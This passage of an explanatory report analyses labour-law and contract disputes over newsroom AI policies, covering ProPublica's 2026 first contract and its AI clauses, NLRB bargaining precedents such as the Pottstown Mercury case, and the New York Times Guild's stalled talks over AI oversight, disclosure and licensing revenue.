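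The NLRB strengthened the union's position on this point in 2023. In a case involving the Wendt Corporation, the board ruled that employers negotiating a first contract cannot defend discretionary changes as past practice (NLRB, *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms*, 2023). It also reaffirmed that employers cannot justify such changes by citing practices from before the union arrived. ProPublica therefore could not rely on having always written its own ethics rules.

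### The exception for editorial integrity

News publishers have another defense, from a dispute at The Mercury, a newspaper in Pottstown, Pennsylvania. In April 1974 its publisher posted a code of ethics and sent every employee a copy with their paycheck. The code barred gifts and discouraged political involvement and community service that might compromise the paper. The publisher, who mentioned Watergate as a reason for the code, considered ethical standards a management prerogative and refused to bargain. The Newspaper Guild filed a charge.

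The NLRB at first ruled that the paper could set the rules in its ethics code on its own but had to bargain over the penalties. In *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980), the D.C. Circuit found this split unworkable because nobody can sensibly negotiate a punishment without discussing the offense. The court also rejected the paper's claim that the First Amendment gave it an absolute right to impose the code.

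But the court accepted that editorial integrity "lies at the core of publishing control," and compared it to a manufacturer's machinery. A publisher could therefore make reasonable rules to protect its credibility without bargaining. The court told the NLRB to review the code rule by rule, weighing the paper's interest in each against its effect on employees. Under that test, a publisher could probably ban gifts meant to influence coverage without bargaining, but probably could not ban community service.

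The case returned to the NLRB, which set out a test in *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987). The test starts from the presumption that an employer must bargain over any rule that affects working conditions. To escape that duty, a publisher must show that the rule protects the core purpose of the enterprise, is narrowly and clearly worded, and applies only to the employees it needs to cover.

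The board ordered the Mercury to rescind its entire code thirteen years after the publisher had posted it. The code applied to maintenance and circulation workers as well as reporters. It required anyone who did not fully subscribe to it to come forward and explain why, which bypassed the union. It also allowed "no excuse for inaccuracies" while requiring prompt corrections, so a reporter who made a mistake could be punished whether they admitted it or hid it.

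The NLRB has since kept the exception narrow. In *Virginia Mason Hospital* (2011), it refused to extend the exception to a hospital that had ordered unvaccinated nurses to wear masks or take antiviral drugs. It noted that even in the Pottstown case it had only assumed, without deciding, that the ethics code protected the paper's core purpose. As a news publisher, ProPublica would have a stronger claim to the exception than a hospital, but it could not cite the Pottstown case as a win for a publisher.

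### Which lines are editorial standards?

The two sides argued in public about the policy as a whole, but the law probably applies differently to its individual lines.

The rule on misleading images, audio and video is the clearest editorial standard, because it protects readers' trust and has little effect on anyone's pay, hours or job. The company has a nearly as strong case for setting the verification rule without bargaining. Judge MacKinnon, who wrote separately in the Pottstown appeal, thought a newspaper should have "untrammeled authority" over standards of workmanship, and checking facts is one of journalism's most basic standards. The union could reply that checking AI output takes time, particularly if managers expect more stories from staff who use AI.

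Disclosure serves readers too, but its wording is vague. A reporter who uses AI to sort documents has to guess whether it played a "meaningful role," and a wrong guess could bring discipline under the code. The board found similar vagueness unacceptable at The Mercury. On privacy, the public statement asks staff to "take care," while the code requires them to "be sure" that AI does not compromise sources or data, which is a lot to ask of a reporter using software that someone else chose.

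The accountability principle is more mixed, because requiring a person to review AI work is an editorial decision, but making staff answerable for that work affects their job security. The union's proposed right to refuse a tool would matter most here, since without it a reporter could be responsible for output from a tool that a manager had insisted on.

The company could argue that the policy's line about AI not replacing journalists' reporting and judgment is a standard of quality. If the line were also a promise about who does the work, it would be a working condition, and the company should have bargained over it.

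Penalties may matter more than this wording. The board held in 1987 that penalties turn a company's opinions or aspirations into working conditions, and that an employer can be vague when it is only announcing its goals. By that standard, the web page alone might not have required bargaining, but a code that makes violations punishable by dismissal very likely would, unless the editorial exception covered it.

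ProPublica's code avoids some of The Mercury's mistakes. Employees attest that they have read it, not that they agree with it, and it has some separate guidelines for business staff. If the disciplinary section is older than the union, ProPublica could also argue that only the AI passage was new, and that the passage applied existing accuracy standards to another tool.

The Pottstown appeal also bears on the decision to adopt AI. The judges endorsed an earlier Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Stewart gave investment in labor-saving machinery as an example of a decision outside the duty to bargain. A publisher could argue that buying AI software is the same kind of decision. But the judges also noted that employers ordinarily must bargain over union demands to limit dismissals, because job security is fundamental to employment. On that reading, ProPublica could have bought an AI system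 without the union's agreement but would still have had to negotiate over a ban on layoffs caused by AI.

### The state of the labor board and the fate of the charge

The union brought its case to a weakened agency, the National Labor Relations Board. In early 2025 President Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox, which left the board without the quorum it needs to decide cases, CJR reported. It lacked a quorum for much of the year. More than 150 employees left the agency in 2025 and it hired eight, according to a press release from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Bloomberg Law's *New NLRB Intake Protocol Delays When Investigations Get Assigned* (2026) reported that more than 600 new charges accumulated during a 43-day government shutdown that fall.

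Two new members restored the quorum in December 2025. The new general counsel, Crystal Carey, prioritized the backlog and did not issue the usual list of precedents to reconsider, according to HR Law Watch's *Return to Normalcy at the NLRB* (2026). By the time the ProPublica union filed, the board could issue decisions again, but getting a case to a decision had become harder.

The union had to meet the NLRB's new two-week deadline for evidence. *Beating the Backlog*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, says the deadline applies to charges filed after October 1, 2025, and that filers must provide detailed factual support, including an outline or timeline of events. Bloomberg Law's *Glitches in New NLRB Docketing System Lead to Case Dismissals* describes a charge that the agency dismissed because the filer missed the deadline, although the filer said the letter setting it never arrived. The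 NLRB defended the system as a way to speed up investigations and said it had always dismissed cases when the filer did not cooperate or provide evidence.

The ProPublica union should have been able to meet the deadline, since it had a published policy, a start date and more than two years of bargaining to document. But the Center for American Progress found that the agency dismissed 34.7% of the charges that unions filed against employers from January 2025 through late April 2026, up from about 20% in 2024. The think tank blames staffing and the new procedures, though a change in the kinds of charges filed could also account for some of the increase.

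A ruling from the board itself would have posed another risk to the union. One member had declined to join the part of the 2023 Wendt decision that overturned a more employer-friendly precedent, and a Republican majority could restore the old rule. ProPublica could then more easily argue that it had always written such policies.

The charge was still open on July 9, just over 13 weeks after the union filed it and near the end of the usual investigation period. Staff ratified their contract on July 31, ending what CWA (2026) called a three-year battle. The contract requires the company to maintain an AI policy.

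An older case suggests how the AI charge may have ended. In December 2023, the month talks began, the union accused ProPublica of "coercive rules." The NLRB's docket for that case, *ProPublica, Inc* (2023), shows that the agency approved the union's request to withdraw the charge on August 11, 2026, eleven days after ratification. With the contract settled, the union may well have dropped the AI charge too, in which case the NLRB would not have had to decide whether a publisher can set its AI rules without bargaining.

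## What ProPublica's July 2026 contract settled

On Friday, July 31, 2026, members of the ProPublica Guild voted overwhelmingly for a four-year contract. By the union's count, it was three years to the day since the company had recognized them. NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* gives these highlights:

- Pay: raises of 13% to 24% over the life of the contract, and salary floors that start at $75,000. About 15% of the unit, including local reporters and business staff, get individual raises.
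- Discipline: a just-cause rule, with due process and representation for anyone facing discipline or dismissal.
- Layoffs: a 14-month recall list, which gives laid-off staff priority for job openings.
- Hybrid work: no more than two days a week in the office, although management can make it three in September 2029.
- Health insurance: terms that the union expects to save members with dependents thousands of dollars every year.
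- AI policy: ProPublica must maintain one, with commitments to transparency about AI use and to human involvement "in the implementation of any AI tools."
- AI committee: members of the unit "will have a say in issues related to technology."

A 13% raise over four years comes to about 3.1% a year, and a 24% raise to about 5.5%. Staff at The Atlantic, whose contract ProPublica's managers had cited as a model for some of their proposals, reached a tentative deal worth an average of 17% over three years, or about 5.4% a year, according to the NewsGuild. Only people near the top of ProPublica's range match that average. The individual raises partly close the gaps between teams and regions that strikers had complained about in April.

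### The AI demands and their results

The Guild won part of what it wanted on three of its AI demands and has reported no result on the other five.

| Demand | Result | What the union has reported |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs because of AI | Not reported | Recall rights after any layoff, but no ban |
| A say in how, why and when ProPublica adopts AI | Partly won | An AI committee that includes union members |
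| A right to keep bargaining over AI | Not reported | Nothing beyond the committee |
| A right to refuse a tool in good faith | Not reported | Just cause, which limits punishment for refusing |
| AI principles in the contract | Partly won | A duty to maintain a policy with two set commitments |
| Disclosure of AI use to readers | Partly won | A commitment to transparency in the policy |
| No surveillance of how staff use AI tools | Not reported | Nothing |
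| Union consent and pay for AI training deals | Not reported | Nothing |

A demand with no reported result may have failed, or the union may have won it and left it out of the highlights. The Guild may also have dropped some demands well before July; on the day of the strike, Olalde told Poynter that the union had already made "concession after concession" on AI. The last two demands come from the list The Objective attributed to 17 nonprofit newsroom unions, and it is unclear how hard the Guild pressed for them in its own talks.

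The contract probably doesn't ban layoffs caused by AI. In its strike announcement, NewsGuild of New York complained that management had "rejected any restrictions on replacing jobs with AI." The same local publicized such restrictions when it won them at The New Republic. According to MediaPost's *'The New Republic' Staff Approves 3-Year Contract*, the magazine may not use AI to do the bargaining unit's work, and Susan DeCarava, the local's president, said the agreement set a new standard, "especially on AI." DeCarava called the ProPublica contract "life-changing" but did not mention AI. The union would probably have announced a win on its most prominent AI demand, but the announcement listed only highlights, so the contract may still include one.

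It is harder to tell whether the contract includes extra severance for AI layoffs. The union's announcement doesn't mention that or the promise about digital replicas, but both could well be in the contract, since the company had volunteered them. The union had fought for a ban, so it might not have wanted to publicize severance, because accepting it meant conceding that AI layoffs can happen.

Management also made some concessions. It had resisted any explicit guarantees in April, CJR reported, but the contract it signed in July contains at least two commitments on AI. These were probably a small concession, because management's published principles already promised disclosure and human review. The union presented transparency as the main gain on AI, and CWA's notice of the deal lists it second, after the raises.

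### The duty to maintain an AI policy

Before July, managers could have tried to withdraw ProPublica's AI principles on their own, although the union would have objected. Now they have to keep an AI policy until the contract expires, probably in 2030.

ProPublica's managers can probably still rewrite the March AI principles. As the union describes it, the contract's AI clause fixes only transparency and human involvement. The principles also covered fact-checking, misleading images and confidential sources, and managers could loosen the rules on any of those without breaking the clause. They might have to bargain over a change that affected working conditions, such as a new penalty.

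Companies look for that kind of flexibility in contract talks, according to lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Unions are more likely to seek work-preservation clauses, which typically require an employer to train its existing workers on new technology or keep skilled staff. The ProPublica union has not reported winning such a clause.

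Even the two fixed commitments leave managers some discretion. For example, managers could stop disclosing AI use whenever it played a "meaningful role", disclose it only when AI mostly wrote the story, and argue that they were still committed to transparency. An arbitrator might disagree, but would have little basis for ruling against them unless the contract defines transparency.

"Human involvement in the implementation" of a tool could mean that a person checks its output, or only that a person decides to install it and oversees the launch. The first reading fits the company's own principles and the union's aim. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Bauder that human involvement was a way to prevent errors and build readers' trust. But Schleuss was talking about a journalist, and the person overseeing a tool at ProPublica could be a product manager.

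Olalde promised that members would be "vigilant in enforcing this contract." Ordinarily the union could take a breach to arbitration, but it has not described the grievance procedure, and some contracts exempt particular matters from arbitration, as the old Rochester contract did with dismissals for performance.

If the AI clause has no such exemption, the union would have an easy case against managers who deleted the policy or removed its promise of transparency. It would have a harder case if they kept the policy but ignored it, for example by publishing an AI-written item without a label. The arbitrator would then have to decide whether the contract requires ProPublica to follow its policy or only to have one, because the union's word, "maintain," could mean either.

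### The AI committee

The committee's role is most likely advisory. "A say" is much weaker than a veto, and if the union had won the power to block new tools, it would presumably have said so.

The committee's influence depends largely on when managers have to consult it. Politico's journalists won their arbitration in December because the company had launched two AI products without the notice and consultation their contract required. An early AI clause at FT Specialist, part of the Financial Times, also required discussion of new introductions of AI, according to Nieman Lab. The ProPublica union has not said whether managers must bring a tool to the committee before launching it. If the contract only creates a committee and lets it meet, managers could launch a tool between meetings without breaching the contract.

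The Guild's proposal to bargain over AI issues as they arose would have given it more power than an advisory committee, where managers can hear objections and proceed anyway. The union may still have a legal right to bargain over tools that change working conditions, unless it waived that right in the contract. But if the contract has the usual no-strike clause, staff have given up the threat of another walkout for four years, which is a long time when AI tools change every few months.

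A committee could still be useful for questions that a contract cannot settle in advance. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, whose members include AP journalists, told the Reuters Institute that the difficult issue was which uses of AI to allow when none of them changes the size of the workforce. Winton thought the AP contract's language was good, but said the union still needed to talk with the company as uses multiplied. ProPublica's staff would bring knowledge to such discussions, since some of them have built investigations around language models. If managers went ahead with a tool despite the committee's warning, the union could use the warning in a later grievance.

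### A tool that drafts summaries

Suppose ProPublica introduces software in 2027 that drafts the takeaways at the top of long articles. For a reporter's year-long investigation of a hospital chain, the software drafts a takeaway stating that understaffing caused eleven deaths. The article reports only that inspectors linked the deaths to understaffing. The reporter fixes the sentence and refuses to use the tool again.

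The union's members on the AI committee can raise the error and ask managers to withdraw the software, but managers can decline if the committee is only advisory. The AI policy doesn't help the reporter much either if an editor checks every draft and readers see a label. If managers later dropped the editor's check to save time, the union could file a grievance over the lack of human involvement. An arbitrator might order managers to restore the check, but the tool would stay in use.

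The editor then gives the reporter a written warning for refusing an instruction. The right to refuse that the Guild had sought would have required only a good-faith belief that the tool would introduce inaccuracies, and one bad draft would probably have been enough. Just cause is less certain protection because arbitrators generally expect employees to follow an instruction first and file a grievance afterward, with exceptions mainly for dangerous or illegal orders.

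The reporter would still have a decent defense, because ProPublica's code holds journalists responsible for what they publish and allows dismissal for lapses. The union could argue that the company was punishing the reporter for taking its accuracy rules seriously. An arbitrator might well cancel the warning or reduce a harsher penalty, but would be less likely to let the reporter keep refusing.

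Just cause would probably help more if the reporter agreed to use the tool. Suppose the reporter, rushing to finish, misses a mistake in the next summary and ProPublica has to publish a correction. To justify discipline, managers would have to show that the reporter was at fault and that the penalty fit the mistake. The union could ask how long the reporter had to check the draft, whether they had been trained, and what managers had done about the first error. Managers would struggle to claim they didn't know about that error if the committee had already discussed it.

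### Layoffs without an AI ban

Just cause protects employees much less against layoffs, which usually result from the employer's finances or a reorganization rather than anything the employee did. Staff at CalMatters, one of the nonprofits whose AI terms the Guild had cited as a model, ratified a first contract with both just cause and AI safeguards on March 10, 2025. Layoffs followed within days, according to NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*.

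The rule does stop an employer from disguising a layoff as a dismissal. A manager who wanted to replace a copy editor with software could not simply dismiss the editor for poor work, because the union could demand evidence and, under the usual procedure, take the case to an arbitrator. The manager would have to lay the editor off, which would put the editor on the recall list.

Recall rights are most useful when the job still exists. If ProPublica laid off an experienced editor and advertised a similar position at lower pay three months later, the editor would have priority for it. But if software had replaced the editor, there might be no similar position to advertise, and the editor would have to wait for a different opening and presumably have the skills for it. Some new jobs created by AI could qualify, but the union has not reported any requirement that ProPublica retrain people for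 them.

The recall list could also help if managers found that a tool made too many mistakes and they needed the editor back. Fourteen months, which the union calls one of the longest recall periods in the industry, may be long enough for them to find out. The list also makes a hasty layoff less attractive, since the company couldn't quickly hire a cheaper replacement. But recall provides no income, so a laid-off employee may have taken another job by then.

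The Guild demanded seniority protections in layoffs but has not reported winning them. Without such protections, managers could keep the staff who used AI most readily and lay off those who had objected to it. The union might challenge those layoffs as punishment for objecting, but it would have to prove the motive, and managers could reply that they had kept the people with the most useful skills.

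Neither just cause nor recall rights would prevent ProPublica from using software to replace someone who resigned. Because ProPublica has no history of layoffs, AI may be more likely to reduce its staff this way than through layoffs.

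## The New York Times newsroom: contract talks since January 2026

Staff at The New York Times were trying to renew their contract while ProPublica's staff were bargaining over their first. The Times Guild represents about 1,500 people, including journalists, advertising staff and support staff. It is the largest bargaining unit in the NewsGuild of New York, according to Labrie's *After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired* (2026).

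The previous contract took more than two years to negotiate. Poynter (2022) reported that more than 1,100 employees walked out for 24 hours in December 2022, the first stoppage of that size at the paper since 1981. The deal that followed set a minimum salary of $65,000 and gave every member an immediate raise of at least 10.6%, according to CWA's *Bargaining Update*.

This time management made its first offer early, in October 2025, and told the Guild that it had never opened with a stronger economic package. The Guild responded when talks began in January 2026. The old contract expired at the end of February. CWA gave the date as February 26, but Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026) and most other coverage gave February 28.

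### The Guild's AI proposal

The Guild presented its AI proposal at the first session. Isaac Aronow, the games editor on its bargaining committee, described much of it to Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*. Together with press reports, the interview gives these main provisions:

- Disclosure: the Times would have to tell readers when it had used AI in a story. Aronow was most concerned about text that AI had generated.
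- Bylines: reporters could take their names off some stories that involved AI.
- Human oversight: a person would have to oversee any use of AI.
- Digital replicas: the contract would protect employees' names, images and likenesses. Aronow did not want the company to create a "robot Isaac" that gave sudoku tips.
- Performance reviews: the contract would protect staff against the use of AI in their reviews.
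- Licensing: staff would get 25% of the net revenue from AI licensing deals.

TheWrap and CJR differ on when reporters could remove their bylines. TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks* reported that they could do so if the Times failed to disclose its use of AI. According to CJR, they could do so if the paper used AI in a story without their knowledge. CJR's version gives reporters more influence over the story because the company would have to involve them beforehand, whereas under TheWrap's version it could keep the byline by adding a label.

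The Guild did not ask for a ban on AI layoffs, which was the most prominent demand at ProPublica. Aronow told Schleuss that the Times contract already had strong language on automation and subcontracting, and credited that language with saving jobs on the sports desk. The Times had closed the desk in 2023 and given its work to The Athletic, a sports site it owns.

A dispute in 2024 suggests that this protection has gaps. The Times decided to cut nine of the 16 positions in its art-production department, whose staff prepare photographs for print. The Guild said the company expected software called Claro to do the work. The Times replied that the cuts were unrelated to its AI efforts and that the new workflow relied on standard tools in use for years, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Union Urges Management to Reconsider 9 Art Department Cuts*. Claro's maker advertises "Applied AI image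 intelligence," so both descriptions may be accurate. The company offered the nine employees voluntary buyouts, which a rule against layoffs may not cover, as at the Associated Press.

### The February offer

At the second session, Aronow said, management returned the AI proposal with every line struck out. It substituted language from the contract of the Times Tech Guild, the separate unit for the company's technology staff. That language would set up a committee to discuss AI, but the newsroom already had one, which Aronow co-chaired.

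On February 18, management offered to accept the Guild's proposal on disability accommodations, which set out how the Times must respond to employees' requests, if the Guild accepted a single paragraph on AI. The paragraph would create a committee where the two sides could keep discussing how generative AI might affect the newsroom. The Guild told members that day that managers were "holding disability accommodations hostage" to undermine its AI proposal.

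The company described the offer to TheWrap as a quick way to settle both issues. The union had proposed that the Times adopt language from the Tech Guild's contract, and the company said "the same logic" applied to the AI paragraph, which also resembled a section of that contract. The union would have gained the accommodation rules it wanted, but it would have given up its whole AI proposal for a committee it already had.

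Negotiators often link unrelated issues, and the Guild was free to refuse. By April 7, the two sides had tentatively agreed on the disability language but still disagreed about AI, so management had apparently dropped its condition linking the two issues.

On the day of the offer, managing editors Carolyn Ryan and Marc Lacey, who represent management in the talks, told staff in a memo that they were "puzzled" by the Guild's tactics and that it had "flooded the negotiations with new issues in every session." Aronow disagreed. The editors' complaint doesn't apply to AI, which the Guild had raised at the start, but it may have had some basis on other subjects. At a session earlier in February, the Guild had asked the company to move more than 50 jobs into the bargaining unit and to give 30 days' notice of every new job, according to Fox Business' *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid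 work*.

The Guild had its own complaint about that session. It had asked for information on several subjects, including the company's existing and planned uses of AI, but managers declined to answer most of the questions in detail, calling them "overly broad" and "speculative," among other things. Questions about future plans may well be speculative, but questions about tools the newsroom already uses are harder to call speculative and fall more plainly under the employer's duty to share information.

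In late February management added to its AI offer. Ryan and Lacey told union members that the latest proposal included an assurance that the company's current guidelines would inform its use of AI, and a guarantee that the Times would not make a digital replica of a member's image, voice or likeness without consent.

Aronow told Schleuss that one of management's counteroffers also contained a waiver, a clause in which a union gives up its right to bargain over something, and that managers would not admit it at the table. Outsiders can't judge the claim without seeing the wording, but if it is true, the offer could have left the union worse off in one respect than having no AI clause at all. Without an AI clause, the Guild could still demand to bargain over a tool that changed working conditions, but with a committee and a waiver, it might only be able to discuss the tool.

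### The Times's own AI rules

The Times adopted principles on generative AI in 2024. Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, and Zach Seward, the editorial director for AI initiatives, issued them, according to InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*. The principles present AI as a tool that serves the paper's mission. *The New York Times adopts AI tools in the newsroom* reported that journalists must manage the work and answer for it. The paper should also tell readers how it used AI and what it did to reduce risks such as bias or inaccuracy.

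In February 2025 the company opened AI training to the newsroom and introduced an internal tool called Echo, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). It also gave staff more specific rules, which allowed them to use AI to summarize articles, brainstorm, and write news quizzes and social media posts. The rules barred them from using it to draft or significantly revise an article, get around a paywall, or publish AI-generated images or video without a label, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. These rules are stricter on drafting than ProPublica's principles, which seem to let software write a first version for staff to check.

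By early 2026 Times staff were using AI in their work. Aronow mentioned a search tool for the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a program called Cheatsheet that goes through large amounts of data, and Google's Gemini. Managers were "pushing hard" for staff to use Glean, an AI assistant. In earlier investigations, reporters had used satellite images and machine learning to find ships evading sanctions, and AI to estimate the size of bombs from craters in Gaza.

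Aronow did not object to these projects. Aronow told Schleuss that the Times was not yet publishing text written by AI and that managers said they would not, "but they could change their minds at any moment."

### The book review and the April letter

On January 6, 2026, the Times published a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by Alex Preston, a freelance critic. In late March, a reader told the paper that the review resembled one The Guardian had published in August 2025. Both critics called one character "lazy" and "Machiavellian." Both also called the novel a love song, or a song of love, to "a country of contradictions," according to the Guardian comparison quoted in FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026).

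Preston told the Times that an AI tool had put material from the Guardian review into his draft and that he had failed to find and remove it, according to the paper's editors' note, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of Watching Over Her* (2026). The Times stopped working with Preston, who had written six reviews for it since 2021. Preston said he had improperly used an AI "editing tool" on his own draft, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026).

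On April 7 the three leaders of the Guild's AI subcommittee, Aronow, Parker Richards and Lydia DePillis, wrote to the publisher, the chief executive and senior editors about the review. They called the paper's AI standards "woefully inadequate." They wrote that the guidelines were often unclear and put the burden on writers and editors instead of the company's leaders. The company told staff to use AI "ethically" but gave them little guidance on what that meant.

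The three also accused the Times of often failing to disclose how it used AI in stories. They wrote that at other times it had credited AI with work Guild members had done. TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'* noted that they named no examples.

The book review is weak evidence for the Guild's contract demands. Preston was a freelancer outside the bargaining unit. The Times could not have disclosed AI use it didn't know about. A rule requiring human oversight probably would not have helped either, because the principles already required editors to review work that involved AI, and the copied passages still stayed up for nearly three months before a reader noticed them.

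The case better supports the complaint about unclear rules. The Times said in its statement about Preston that "reliance on A.I. and inclusion of unattributed work" seriously violated its standards for both staff and freelancers. Copying another critic obviously violates those standards, but the Times also encourages its staff to use AI, and the word "reliance" doesn't specify how much use is too much. The internal rule against significantly revising an article with AI is similarly unclear. A reporter who asks a chatbot to tighten three paragraphs may not know whether that is a significant revision, and could face discipline for guessing wrong.

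Lacey replied to staff the same day. He agreed that strong guidelines protected the paper's integrity and readers' trust, but objected to writing "restrictions and prohibitions into a contract lasting several years." He argued that the technology was changing so quickly that the Times had to stay flexible. In the parts of the reply quoted by TheWrap, he did not address whether the rules were clear.

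### The April 27 session

Management responded to the AI proposal again on April 27. Aronow told CJR that the response struck or altered most of the Guild's provisions, including the one on human oversight. According to Aronow, managers said they cared about the same issues but treated the idea of contract protections with "scorn and disdain."

People with direct knowledge of the talks told CJR that management had offered the guarantee on digital replicas and addressed concerns about AI in performance reviews, but they did not give the terms on reviews. Axios first reported that the Guild opposed AI "as an evaluation metric," then corrected this to say that the Guild opposed the use of AI in the reviews. So the Guild may have been worried about managers using software to assess people's work. The Tech Guild accused the company of using AI for something similar in May, according to NewsGuild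 of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026).

Aronow's account is compatible with that of CJR's unnamed sources. By late April, management had made concessions on AI uses that affect employees personally, but it was resisting enforceable rules on how the newsroom produces journalism. Labor law gives management some reason to treat the two issues differently, since a publisher can claim more freedom over editorial standards.

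### Are published principles enough?

The Times argues that its public principles, which it can revise, already provide industry-leading protection. Aronow responds that a contract without restrictions would give managers "complete control" over AI.

The company's case for flexibility is strongest against rules that are too broad or too specific. A clause requiring human oversight of "any" AI use could cause problems even for tools the Guild likes. When a reporter uses AI to search thousands of documents, nobody reads all those the software ranks as irrelevant, so a strict arbitrator might find that the reporter had not overseen the search properly. Managers therefore had a reasonable case for altering the clause.

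Management had a weaker case for keeping human review out of the contract entirely, since the Times's own principles already require it. The two sides could limit the clause to text, images and audio that the paper publishes, and exclude reporters' research tools. Even if the technology improves, it might still be wise for an editor to read an article before publication.

It could, however, mean that the requirement prevents the Times from offering some products. Suppose the Times wanted to send each subscriber a personal news summary every morning. Editors could test the system and read a sample, but they could not read millions of summaries. A contract that required a person to approve every item would rule out the product unless the Guild agreed to an exception. Managers presumably want to keep the flexibility to offer such products. The Guild would have a reason to insist on the clause,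 since readers would be getting text that no journalist had checked.

Management's offer on digital replicas also weakens its general objection to contract language. Software for imitating voices and faces changes quickly too, yet the company offered to guarantee for the life of a contract that it would not copy employees without their consent. It may have given up little by making that offer.

The February assurance about guidelines was much weaker. If the company's guidelines only have to "inform" its use of AI, managers could consult them and then do something else. The offer also left managers free to revise the guidelines as the technology changed.

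ProPublica's managers made much the same argument before they agreed to maintain an AI policy with two fixed commitments, one of them to transparency. The Times could do the same and still revise most of its rules on its own. The Guild might not accept this, since its members already complain that the Times promises transparency without saying what transparency requires.

Aronow's phrase "complete control" is an overstatement. Even if the Guild won nothing on AI, the language on automation and subcontracting would presumably remain, and managers would still have to bargain over some changes to working conditions unless the union had waived that right. The phrase is more accurate for rules on disclosure and human review, which mainly protect readers and which the Guild would have little power to enforce without a contract clause.

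Jim Luttrell, a senior editor who chairs the Guild unit, said in May that management agreed with the union about what the protections should be but did not want to "put it in a contract," according to Fox News' *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract, AI protections*. The Guild's April letter, however, called the existing standards inadequate. If the letter is right, the Guild would need clearer wording as well as a way to enforce it, because copying those standards into the contract would leave an arbitrator to work out what "ethically" means.

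### AI and the other four priorities

The Guild named five core priorities and did not publicly rank them. Its demands and management's reported positions in the first half of 2026 were roughly these:

| Priority | What the Guild wanted | What management offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Enforceable rules on its use, and a share of licensing revenue | Consent for digital replicas, something on performance reviews, and reliance on current guidelines |
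| Pay | Raises that keep up with living costs and reflect the company's profits | 3% a year |
| Health care | Affordable coverage and more company money for the health fund | A revised funding plan that stressed sharing the cost |
| Hybrid work | A continued guarantee of remote work | An end to the guarantees on March 1, 2027 |
| Union coverage of jobs | More than 50 excluded jobs, and The Athletic's staff, in the unit | A separate unit for The Athletic if its staff want one |

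Pay was probably the most expensive issue. Raoul Anchondo, an editor on the bargaining committee, told Labrie that accepting 3% would amount to a pay cut, since housing costs had risen 4.4% in the past year. The company had made more than $431 million in profit the year before. Management blamed the Guild for the lack of progress. A spokesperson told Fox News on May 20 that the Guild had not responded to the company's wage proposals in 225 days. The Guild had publicly criticized the offer by then but, according to the company, had not made a counteroffer.

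Hybrid work affected many members' daily lives more directly than AI did. Management's proposal would have let the company require staff to come in five days a week from March 2027, and would have taken away three guaranteed weeks of remote work a year.

The dispute over The Athletic could be an obstacle to any deal. Ryan and Lacey wrote in January that the Guild had indicated it would reject a contract that left The Athletic's staff out of the unit. The company said it would recognize a separate unit, because The Athletic's newsroom has its own leadership. Luttrell answered that The Athletic's journalists do the work the Times sports desk used to do. If the editors described the Guild's position correctly, that position carried a legal risk, because neither a union nor an employer may hold up a contract by insisting on a change in which jobs the unit covers.

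Aronow called AI and this dispute "interlinked." In both, the Guild is trying to keep the unit's work from going to software or to employees of another newsroom.

Apart from the licensing share, most of the AI demands would have cost the company little. Labeling stories and asking consent for replicas are cheap compared with raises for 1,500 people. That might make AI easier to settle once the two sides agree on pay and health care. But they still disagree about who controls the newsroom's methods, and managers can't settle that simply by offering more money.

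### Protests and the latest position

In early March, hundreds of Guild members emailed Times executives about the five priorities, scheduling the emails one a minute from before 8 a.m. Some staff were also frustrated with the union for not making more progress, according to Breaker's *NYT labor pains*. On April 16, members brought newspapers stenciled in red with "REAL A.I. GUARDRAILS" to an all-company meeting.

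On May 20, more than 100 employees rallied outside the Times building. That week, more than 500 staff had joined another mass email, and members had protested silently while the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, spoke at a staff meeting. The day before the rally, the union filed a charge unrelated to AI with the National Labor Relations Board after someone removed "Fair Contract Now" signs from desks. An unnamed Times insider told Fox News that the cleaning crew had made an honest mistake.

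On September 17, members handed out fliers to guests arriving at the paper's 175th anniversary gala in Manhattan, while a truck with a digital billboard showed messages about the contract. The protest focused on health care costs and AI, according to A.J. Katz's *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (2026). Members said a police officer had warned that they could be arrested if they entered a restricted area. On September 22, the Guild sent top executives a letter of protest and accused management of trying to "silence" employees, according to Katz's *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested* (2026).

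The union said health care costs and AI were still sticking points when *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK* (Phillips, 2026) described the protest on September 26. Public reports from October to early December 2026 mention no deal, strike vote or new offer. There is also no sign that management has declared a legal impasse and imposed its terms on AI, although TheWrap used the word "impasse" loosely in February.

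The Guild has been able to strike since the contract expired, but so far it has relied on protests. In the previous round, members walked out about 21 months after their contract expired. By early December 2026, a little over nine months had passed since the latest expiration without a new contract.

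## The Times Guild's claim to a share of AI licensing revenue

In January 2026 the Guild proposed that the Times put 25% of its net revenue from licensing content to AI companies into a fund for employees. Management rejected the proposal. Isaac Aronow of the bargaining committee told NewsGuild that managers struck out the payment but left in language about the company's ability to sell the staff's work for AI training. If so, the company could have cited a signed contract as the union's consent to such sales. The Guild was still making the demand in late April, according to CJR.

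### The argument over resale

Aronow bases the argument on the existing contract. If the Times licenses one of Aronow's articles to a publication in Brazil, Aronow gets a percentage of the income. But if the Times licenses everything its staff have written to an AI company, the staff get nothing, which Aronow called "completely unfair."

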